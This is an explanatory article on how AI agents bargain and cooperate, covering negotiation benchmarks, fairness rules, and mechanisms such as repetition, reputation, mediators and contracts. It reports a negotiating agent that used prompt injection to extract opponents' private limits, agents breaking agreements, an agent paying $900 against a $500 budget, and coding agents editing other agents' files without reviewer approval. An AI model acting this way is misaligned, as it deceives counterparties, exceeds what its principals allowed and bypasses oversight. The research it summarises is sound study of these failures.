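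The loss need not be large. With numbers spread evenly from 10 to 14, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1. The parties miss 44% of worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get 84% of the total possible gain. If the mill's cost were certain to be below 11 and the bakery's value above 13, the theorem wouldn't apply, and a fixed price of 12 would produce a sale every time. The theorem also assumes that the parties can't check each other's reports, so it might not apply to agents that can inspect each other's code, though inspection can also reveal an agent's bargaining position.

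### Promises and prizes that can't be split

Even when neither side has secrets, a deal can fail because one side must act first. If the bakery pays today for flour due in three months, the mill could keep the money without delivering the flour. A bakery that expects this won't pay, and both firms lose a profitable deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several simulated weeks, with nothing to enforce it. The agents broke their agreements with cooperative partners in 16 to 90% of episodes. Instructions or incentives to keep the agreements reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1%. Another remedy is an enforceable contract. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) found that contracts that agents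 negotiated themselves could improve cooperation.

Indivisible stakes are easier to deal with. If the bakery wants the joint delivery on Monday and the hotel wants it on Friday, they can toss a coin, much as two countries could use a simulated war to allocate a territory. But the loser has to accept the result, so indivisible stakes often raise the problem of commitment again.

### Two fair rules and no deal

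Agents that know each other's payoffs and keep their promises can still fail to agree because they have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose the bakery's developer built its agent to follow Nash's rule, while the hotel's agent follows Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The bakery's agent asks for 66.7 sacks and the hotel's agent for 38.2, a total of 104.9, which is 4.9 more than the 100 available. Each is asking only for what an impartial rule gives it, but if neither gives way, they lose all 100 sacks. If each agent had followed the other's rule, their demands would have added up to 95.1, leaving 4.9 sacks unclaimed.

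Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, a conflict between agents whose developers trained them separately to follow inconsistent rules. It doesn't arise in every bargaining problem. In one of their examples, two people want to attend a concert together. If they choose Bach they get 3 and 2, if they choose Stravinsky they get 2 and 3, and if they split up they get nothing. Every impartial rule supports tossing a coin, which gives each an expected 2.5. But if Bach gives them 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each, there are three reasonable answers. Bach has the higher total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off person, and a coin toss maximises Nash's product, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

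To see how this affects learning agents, the researchers trained pairs of them in four games. Two of the games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid, had a single obvious way to cooperate. The others were a repeated version of the unequal concert game and an unequal version of the coin game. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically still cooperated. In the unequal games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if both agents followed the same idea of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones.

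Agents designed to retaliate against defection also punished some moves that followed an impartial rule. In the unequal coin game, the total payoff was highest if both agents always collected the shared coins, but this benefited one agent more than the other. An impartial rule that values equality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally take a private coin, and the retaliating agents classified some of these moves as defection.

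To address this, the researchers gave each agent a list of acceptable rules. If its partner seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent chooses again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that it still considers defection. In the repeated concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

But a flexible agent can be exploited. If the bakery's agent accepts either rule and the hotel's agent accepts only Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they will settle on 61.8 sacks for the bakery, so each firm would like its own agent to be the stubborn one. If two flexible agents toss a coin to choose the rule, the bakery gets 66.7 sacks when only its agent insists on its preferred rule, an average of 64.2 when neither does, 61.8 when only the hotel's agent does, and nothing when both do. These payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, the game in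 which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

The temptation to insist depends on how much the rules differ. The bakery gains 2.4 sacks by insisting against a flexible agent but loses 61.8 by insisting against a stubborn one, so insisting is worthwhile only if the hotel's agent is less than about 4% likely to insist. In the unequal concert game, with one player insisting on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, the threshold is one third. An agent trained to follow a single rule may never make this calculation and may insist however likely the other agent is to do the same.

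The experiments used simple agents that knew each other's payoffs. The results are good evidence that separately trained agents can fail in this way, but not of how often commercial agents will fail.

### How language models negotiate

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to bargain (MIT Sloan, 2026). A language model usually has no explicit rule for dividing gains, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how it divides them.

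Recent models rarely fail to close a simple deal. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models each took part in 1,800 price negotiations with a simulated buyer or seller whose limits and behaviour the researchers had programmed. When a mutually beneficial price existed, 12 of the models agreed on one at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did so 52% of the time. When no such price existed, the models almost never agreed to a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business for a year. Of the 12,060 negotiations they completed with honest suppliers, 73 failed, although the models also abandoned about a tenth of the sessions they opened.

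The models differed more in the terms they got. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the 12 stronger models captured 52 to 69% of the range between the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest, counting a failed negotiation as zero. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer captured 39%. These figures measure how well an agent served its own side. Once a deal is made, a higher price only moves money from buyer to seller, so a better score doesn't mean better cooperation.

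Every model in the test did worse when the other side's messages gave real clues to its attitude. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact odds on the other side's hidden characteristics closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal program.

#### Warmth, dominance and concessions

The largest experiment was a competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025 (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). They asked 278 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness).

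Warm agents earned more points on average. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more than submissive ones. So warmth seems to have helped mainly by keeping talks from breaking down. If so, it may help newer models less, since they close nearly every deal anyway. The participants also wrote their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing instructions. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will put up with rudeness.

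Two of the most successful agents used tactics that depend on at least one side being a machine. One extracted its opponents' private limits with *prompt injection*, a message that tricks a language model into following someone else's instructions. It was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for how satisfied its opponents said they were. The other prepared at length before each negotiation and hid its reasoning. It earned the most points in negotiations with several issues to trade off, and it ranked second for opponents' satisfaction.

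*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. If a player who values a blue chip at $0.20 trades it to one who values it at $0.90, the trade creates $0.70 for them to share. The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same games with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program.

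In the version with three colours, GPT-4o's groups achieved 62% of the maximum gain and the human groups 59%. People tended to offer about one chip for each chip they requested. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, up to five for one, and accepted most proposals. The statistical program requested more than it offered, and the others in its group often refused, yet its groups achieved 74 to 80% of the maximum across the versions of the game. Every group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would do against the statistical program. Both language models date from 2024. Newer ones seem to concede less, judging by *E-Commerce Bench*, where Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6, the lowest-scoring model, kept 60%.

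#### Models from different companies

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) come closest to testing normative disagreement between commercial models. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain. But the weakest models from each company accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

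When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The two sides were equally capable, so a difference in skill can't explain these shares. The companies' models apparently have different habits for dividing a gain. A Qwen buyer's usual 70% and an OpenAI seller's usual 60% add up to 130% of the gain, a much bigger conflict than the one over the flour.

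Language models are not as rigid as the agents in the flour example, however. When Alibaba's strongest model sold to the other companies' strongest models, it kept an average of only 27% of the gain. Here different habits led to lopsided deals, which may be better than no deal but leave a seller who chose the wrong company's model with less of the gain. Liang and Xu report that more capable agents got better prices in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's employees. Their own results suggest that this advantage doesn't always carry over to deals between different companies' models.

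The discount factors that the researchers gave the agents had an even larger effect. They accounted for 90% of what the experiment's design could explain about the variation in how the agents divided the gain. A firm might therefore get a better deal by telling its agent to be patient, however much money delay costs the firm. But each agent in the experiment knew the other's discount factor for certain, whereas an agent in a real negotiation may be bluffing about how long it can wait.

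The agents were also slow, taking an average of 2.98 rounds when theory predicted 1.25. With both discount factors at 0.9, delay and other losses left them with 74.7% of the possible gain, compared with 97.5% in theory. The delay matters little if a round takes a few seconds, but much more if a manager must approve each offer.

#### Harder deals

In most of these tests, agents negotiate a price or a quantity whose value they can calculate. They do worse when they have to work out what a contract is worth. In Sajja and colleagues' catering test, prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. In one especially unpredictable version, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides. A simple program that lowered its demands as the deadline approached did better. The models could have added clauses for lost deliveries, but didn't unless prompted.

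An agent can also close a deal that its principal would have refused. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer's budget was $500. This is a failure of control rather than cooperation, but a benchmark that counted only completed deals would record it as a success.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that agents reached better outcomes with structured protocols than in free conversation. It also notes that results can change with the model and the software around it, which makes percentages from different studies hard to compare.

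### A rule that every maker's agents would accept

Developers could prevent normative disagreement by adopting the same rule in advance, which might be easier than agreeing on one during a negotiation. The bakery knows that Nash's rule would give it more flour, but a company that builds agents for thousands of bakeries and hotels may not know which rule would favour its customers overall.

Even a rule that everyone accepted would depend on agents reporting their preferences honestly. If the hotel's agent claimed to value every sack equally, as the bakery does, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would divide the flour 50-50. The hotel would gain 16.7 sacks by lying under Nash's rule and 11.8 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Both rules also start from the disagreement point, so an agent may profit by threatening to make failure worse for the other side. Researchers working on *safe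 Pareto improvements* are trying to reduce this danger.

Averaging the bakery's and the hotel's proposals doesn't solve the problem either. It would give the bakery 64.2 sacks, but agents who know they will average have a reason to arrive with more extreme rules. They would need some way to decide which rules are allowed, and they could disagree about that too.

Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the axioms behind the rules and choose among them. It is not clear why agents with opposing interests would agree more easily on axioms than on rules. The bakery's agent could argue for independence of irrelevant alternatives and the hotel's agent for monotonicity. Both axioms are reasonable, but each agent would be defending the one that was worth 4.9 sacks to its owner.

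## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts compared

Agents that agree on a deal may still break it. If the bakery and the hotel agree to give each other their delivery slots, each firm still gains 1 if its agent keeps the slot. A *cooperation mechanism* changes the situation so that self-interested agents do better by cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms: repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts. Its prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the delivery game: 2 each if both give, 1 each if both keep, and, if only one keeps, 3 for the keeper and 0 for the giver.

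All four mechanisms leave the agents free to act as they could before, and none adds payoff from outside. Talking beforehand doesn't count as such a mechanism, because keeping is still the dominant strategy whatever the agents have told each other.

### How each mechanism works

#### Repetition

Suppose the bakery and the hotel play the delivery game weekly, and after each round they play again with probability *c*. Neither agent ever knows that a round is the last, whereas in the ten-round version cooperation unravelled backwards from a known last round.

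Under a strategy called *grim trigger*, an agent gives until somebody keeps, and from then on it always keeps. If both agents follow it, the bakery can expect a total of

2 + 2*c* + 2*c*² + … = 2/(1 − *c*).

If the bakery's agent keeps this week instead, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later week, for a total of

3 + *c* + *c*² + … = 3 + *c*/(1 − *c*).

Giving is at least as good as keeping when 2 ≥ 3(1 − *c*) + *c*, that is, when *c* is at least 1/2. With *c* = 0.8, giving is worth 10 and keeping 7. With *c* = 0.3, giving is worth about 2.9 and keeping about 3.4, so cooperation fails.

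The threat is credible, because once both agents have switched to keeping, neither gains by giving alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if it never relies on a threat that an agent wouldn't carry out. But under grim trigger, a single mistaken order ends cooperation for good. *Tit for tat*, which gives at first and then copies the other player's last move, can recover more easily. It did especially well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

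#### Reputation

If the bakery deals with a different firm each week, the firm it cheats cannot retaliate, but other firms can if they find out what happened. As before, the bakery gains 1 now by keeping and loses 1 in every later week, so *c* must be at least 1/2.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, proved a general version for a game in which one player incurs a cost to give another a larger benefit. Cooperation among strangers can last if the weight players put on the next round is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is 1/2 in the delivery game. The players don't need a full public record if the recipient truthfully tells everyone what the donor did. If nobody outside the pair learns what happened, self-interested players never cooperate.

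Reputation requires more judgment than repetition does. Suppose the hotel keeps its slot when it meets a known cheat. If the hotel's next partner sees only the hotel's own moves, it can't tell that the hotel was punishing a cheat, and may punish the hotel in turn. Firms then have a reason not to punish cheats. A rule called *standing* avoids this by blaming a firm for keeping only if its partner was in good standing. To apply the rule, an agent needs to know about its partner's past partners, and about their partners too.

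#### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision. Suppose the mediator announces in advance that it will give both slots if both agents delegate, and will keep the slot of an agent that delegates alone. The bakery's payoffs are then:

| | Hotel delegates | Hotel keeps | Hotel gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bakery delegates** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Bakery keeps** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
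| **Bakery gives** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

As long as the mediator does what it announced, the bakery never gets less by delegating than by keeping, and it gets 1 more if the hotel delegates too.

#### Contracts

Suppose both agents sign a contract under which a lone keeper pays the other firm 1.5. A lone keeper then ends up with 1.5 instead of 3, and a lone giver with 1.5 instead of 0. If the hotel gives, the bakery gets 2 by giving and 1.5 by keeping. If the hotel keeps, the bakery gets 1.5 by giving and 1 by keeping. Giving is now strictly dominant, as it would be with any payment above 1. If both agents give, neither firm pays.

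The contract has to bind both sides. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Contracts also need someone to enforce them and a form of payment that both sides value.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues combined these arguments in one theorem, which applies whenever every player in a one-off game strictly prefers some other outcome to a Nash equilibrium of that game. With a mediator or a contract, the players can reach the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition also makes this possible if the continuation probability is high enough, and so does reputation if players can see one another's full histories, including those of past partners.

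The proof extends the idea of grim trigger:

1. Every player plans to do its part in the better outcome.
2. If anyone departs from the plan, the players fall back on the old equilibrium.
3. This threat is credible because in an equilibrium no player gains by changing only its own action.
4. The mechanism has to make the fallback cost a player more than it gains by departing.

With repetition, a player that departs gains *G* once and then loses *L* in every later round. It gains nothing overall by departing if *G* is at most *L* × *c*/(1 − *c*). In the delivery game *G* and *L* are both 1, so the threshold is again 1/2. With reputation, the players use the standing rule to decide whom to punish. With a mediator, the plan is for the players to propose, vote for and delegate to a mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates. With a contract, each player that does its part collects a payment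 from every other player. If the payment is large enough, doing one's part is the dominant strategy, and when everyone does so the payments cancel out.

However, universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the hotel's agent always keeps, never delegates and refuses every contract, the bakery's agent can do no better than to keep as well. The theorem shows that rational agents can cooperate, but gives no reason to expect cooperation instead of defection. It also covers only the players' payoffs, not those of outsiders such as the mill.

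### Which mechanisms worked for language models

To find out which equilibrium agents reach in practice, the researchers tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

- **The trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they don't.
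- **The traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting a rival who asks 5 by asking 4 therefore earns 6, and the same reasoning drives both prices down to 2.
- **The public goods game.** Three players each keep 1 or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three. Each contribution returns only 0.5 to the contributor, but all three get 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.

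In repeated play and in the reputation games, the continuation probability was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. Because the memory is so short, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, which may rely on empty threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, three rounds of punishment reduce a defector's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, which is more than the 1 it gains by defecting. For mediators and contracts, each agent drafted a proposal, all the agents voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

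The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The last column gives the average after simulated selection, explained below.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
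| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected nearly all the time. Every mechanism raised the average, but by very different amounts.

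Contracts did better than mediators almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the three two-player games, the two mechanisms were about equally good. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates is fragile in larger groups because a single agent can stop it by not delegating, as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but much less well with a third player or a choice of four prices.

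A high average doesn't mean that every agent did well. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have got from full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected, so its owner might have preferred no contract, although its results varied widely between runs. Contract payments can transfer money between agents as well as deter cheating, and Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

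### What happens when owners switch to better models

Owners will probably replace agents that perform badly. The researchers modelled this with *replicator dynamics*, a method from evolutionary biology in which types that earn more than average become more common and types that earn less become rarer. They started with equal shares of the six configurations and ran the process for 1,000 steps.

Suppose half of all purchasing agents use grim trigger, the other half always keep, and random pairs play the repeated delivery game with *c* = 0.8. When two grim-trigger agents meet, each averages 2 per round. When a grim-trigger agent meets one that always keeps, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 afterwards, an average of 0.8, while its opponent averages 1.4. Two agents that always keep get 1 each. The grim-trigger agents therefore earn (2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4 on average and the others earn (1.4 + 1)/2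 = 1.2, so grim trigger spreads. Its advantage grows as it spreads, because its users meet one another more often.

In the one-off game, by contrast, keeping always earns an agent 1 more than giving, so the givers die out. Selection therefore lowered the average from 0.07 to 0.02 without a mechanism, but raised it to about 1 with repetition, mediators or contracts. Models that used a mechanism poorly became rarer, and the remaining models almost always cooperated with one another. The researchers couldn't run the same calculation for reputation, where partners change every round.

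The outcome depends on the starting mix of agents. In the example, grim trigger spreads only if more than a quarter of the agents already use it. If fewer do, they meet too many agents that always keep, and defection becomes universal. Starting with equal shares of six models may therefore have favoured cooperation.

Replicator dynamics also assumes a very large population, and selection can work differently in a small one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents contribute to a shared pot over ten rounds. Each agent started with 40 units, and if the pot fell short of 120, the agents risked losing everything they had kept. Within a group, whoever contributes less always ends up with more, even if the shortfall hurts everyone. When the whole population was a single group, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed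 least relative to its partners. With a 90% risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random.

In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share, when the risk was moderate or high. A model that causes its group to fail can still do better than its partners, but it does worse than agents in groups that succeed. Huynh and colleagues didn't test mediators or contracts, which might have removed the advantage of contributing less.

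### Why a fuller record did not help

The average for reputation fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when agents could see information about past partners, which should have helped because the standing rule needs it. The drop is small compared with the variation between games, but we see no sign that the extra information helped. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, raising the continuation probability from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32, although it should have encouraged cooperation.

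The models' behaviour towards their partners explains part of this. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against an agent that had defected in its previous round. But they also cooperated less with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which gave agents little reason to keep a good record.

Seeing more of the past can make agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the agents saw more of the history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds, and 21% when it saw 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length largely restored cooperation, so the agents were reacting mainly to old defections that stayed in view,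 not to the length of the text. This can at most partly explain the reputation results, because these agents met the same partners every round and CoopEval's histories were much shorter.

Agents may also read the same record differently. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, who found that well-known reputation rules can become unstable when agents' private observations diverge. In CoopEval the records were accurate, but each agent had to decide whether a past defection was cheating or justified punishment. If two agents disagree, one may see the other's punishment as a new offence.

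Sharing judgments might work better than sharing raw records. Zhu and colleagues let agents broadcast messages about how others had behaved, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Across eight models, this gossip consistently increased cooperation, and persistent defectors gradually lost their partners' help. Simple good-or-bad labels could not fully replace the messages. Because the games and models differed from CoopEval's, it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the gossip format.

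### Do the results hold outside textbook games?

The CoopEval prompts told each agent to maximise its total points. The researchers hid the names of the games and called the actions "A0" and "A1", but in a published transcript, Gemini 3 Flash still recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". An agent that recognises the game can recall the textbook answer. The software also carried out every contract and mediator's plan perfectly, at no cost. Newer models have since replaced all six configurations, so the exact scores are out of date, but the reasons each mechanism can work don't depend on the model.

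The instruction to maximise points probably had a large effect. In the shared-pot game, contributing is pointless if there is no risk of loss, yet four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 20.9 of its 40 units on average. It still gave 18.0 when the researchers replaced words such as "disaster" with neutral ones, but just 0.3 when they added that only its own final payoff mattered. Not all the other models reacted so strongly, and Grok 4.20 still gave almost everything. A firm that simply tells its agent to "handle deliveries" may therefore get one that is much more generous than the agents in CoopEval and that may not notice when generosity is useless.

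*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a richer setting. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish doubled each month up to that limit, so each agent could safely take 10 tons. If each took 12, the stock would fall from 100 tons to 80 in the second month and 40 in the third, when it would run out. The agents could talk after each catch, but nothing enforced their agreements. Across this and two similar scenarios, GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, preserved the shared resource for a full year in 53% of runs. Adding a greedy newcomer reduced this to 33%. Conversation cut overuse by 21%, which suggests that talk can help when agents meet repeatedly, even though it doesn't remove the dilemma in a single round.

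The Concordia contest of 2024 tested whether agents could cooperate in situations their designers hadn't seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 teams, whose agents haggled over fruit, organised a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, chose a pub with friends and took part in a reality show. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), the average was 0.43. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion or for discouraging antisocial behaviour, which CoopEval's simple choices don't test. But every team had to use Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, and several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. The results therefore show which skills were hard for those agents, but they don't establish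 what current agents can do.

Agents in *CoopEval* needed a mechanism before they would cooperate. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), which used a more realistic test and newer models, found instead that coding agents helped each other when they weren't supposed to. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each could edit only its own files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, the file's owner often made the change itself, although it gained nothing by doing so. This happened at least once in 59% of runs in an artificial test and 95% of runs with code from real projects. The researchers tested one model from each of four companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

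Such favours can hurt people who aren't there. In tasks where the obvious change would break another team's software, 44% of the favours broke it, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always found the safe alternative.

The two sets of results may differ because of how much the helper gives up. Giving up a delivery slot leaves the giver 1 worse off, while editing a file takes an agent very little effort. When Choudhury and colleagues cut the number of steps GPT-6 Luna could take on each task from 15 to 4, the share of tasks with a favour fell from 86% to zero. Agents may therefore still need a mechanism to cooperate when they give up a lot by helping, and a restriction on helping when they give up little. Telling agents to send their requests only to the reviewer left favours in 61% of tasks, because owners saw the requests in a shared channel and volunteered.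 Telling them to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours completely.

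## Contracts that agents write themselves: enforcement, identity and disputes

Contracts gave the best results in *CoopEval*, but its software carried out every term perfectly and at no cost. Real contracts are harder to run. One side proposes terms, the other accepts, both perform, and somebody checks that they did. If one party breaks the contract, the two may enter a dispute, renegotiate or end the relationship. AI agents make the early steps fast and cheap. Most of the problems they add come later, when somebody has to work out what happened and who is responsible.

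### What binding promises can achieve

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Formal contracts move payoff between these agents depending on what they do, like the 1.5 payment in the delivery game. The researchers proved that if agents can see everything that happens and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff.

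The split may be very uneven, because in their model one agent proposes a contract and the others can only accept or refuse it. In the delivery game, refusal leaves each firm with 1. The bakery's agent can propose that both firms give and that the hotel then pays the bakery 0.9. Under the same proposal, a firm that keeps while the other gives must pay 2.5. Both agents then do best by giving, and the bakery ends up with 2.9 and the hotel with 1.1.

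Promises work less well when each agent can make them without the other's signature. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that when players can announce binding payments before they act, the outcome can be inefficient even if contracting is free and nobody has secrets. Suppose only the bakery can make promises. It does best by offering the hotel slightly more than 1 for the hotel's slot and keeping its own. The bakery then gets almost 2 and the hotel just over 1, for a total of 3 when 4 was possible.

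If both firms can make promises, each can offer the other 1 for giving. The payments cancel out when both give, and neither firm gains by keeping. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a game that has the same structure. But the arrangement only just holds, and it fails if a lone keeper gets 3.5 instead of 3. The bakery can then promise to return whatever the hotel pays it, offer slightly more than 1 for the hotel's slot, and keep its own, for a payoff of almost 2.5. The hotel can do the same. Mutual giving produces only 4 in total, so it can't give both firms as much as each could get by changing its promise.

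Geffner and colleagues fix this by having the players make promises over several rounds. Each promise is capped, and another round follows only if everyone agrees. Suppose the mill would gain 10 if it and the bakery both moved to a new ordering system, but the bakery would lose 3. If only one moves, each loses 2, and if neither moves, both get 0. With a single large promise, the mill has no reason to offer more than about 1. That is enough to make the bakery move if it expects the mill to move, but it leaves the bakery with about −2. With a cap of 1, the mill can promise 1 in each of six rounds, payable only if both move. The mill then ends up with 4 and the bakery with 3. If the mill stops early, both stay with the old system and get 0. The cap matters because it keeps each promise too small to give a player reason to move if its partner stays.

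The researchers proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can reach any division of the highest total payoff that makes everyone better off than in the original equilibrium. They note that agents may still fail to find such a division, or may disagree about which one to aim for. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) extends the question to pairs in which one side has information and the other makes the decision. Its payments depend on verified facts, so a real trade would need someone to do the verifying.

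### Proposal and acceptance

An agent can negotiate thousands of small contracts that no manager would have time for, but it can also sign bad ones. In the catering test described earlier, Sajja and colleagues ran 162 negotiations, and 159 ended in a contract. About 15% of those contracts weren't good for both sides. Agents often accepted a worse offer than one they had already rejected.

What agents know about each other affects the terms they agree on. Wyse and colleagues had agents bargain over points in a game where one could manage alone and the other needed help. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position, the stronger one secured a net 12.9 points, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. An agent that reveals too much about its owner's needs may therefore get worse terms.

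A principal can limit the damage by capping what its agent may spend, or by approving large contracts itself. The other side needs to know about these limits. If the bakery's agent signs for 1,000 sacks and the baker disowns the deal, the mill has to show that the agent was acting for the bakery.

### Code or plain language

Wyse and colleagues used a board game to compare contracts that software can execute with contracts in ordinary language. Two agents cross a grid of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's chips. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. In the main version, an agent can promise to supply chips for its partner's later moves but can't hand them over immediately. Without a contract, the six models failed to keep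 32% of these promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate one of three contracts before play:

- **Coded.** The agents agree who will pay for which squares. A language model turns the deal into a structured file, both agents approve it, and software makes the payments.
- **Natural-language.** The conversation itself is the contract. Before each move, a language model acting as judge reads it and decides whether the deal covers that move.
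- **Points.** Each agent can promise the other some of its 20 points for finishing, and software transfers them at the end.

The table shows the agents' joint score as a share of the maximum. It also covers a second version of the game, in which agents could swap chips on the spot.

| | Joint score, promised help | Both finish, promised help | Joint score, immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 81% |
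| Coded | 89% | 79% | 84% |
| Natural-language | 75% | 57% | 73% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 82% |

Coded contracts added 12 percentage points when help came later but only 3 when agents could swap at once, which fits the idea that they mainly help by making promises reliable. But where one agent could finish alone, the coded contract raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and had no significant effect on the stronger agent's score, so the stronger agent's owner would have little reason to sign.

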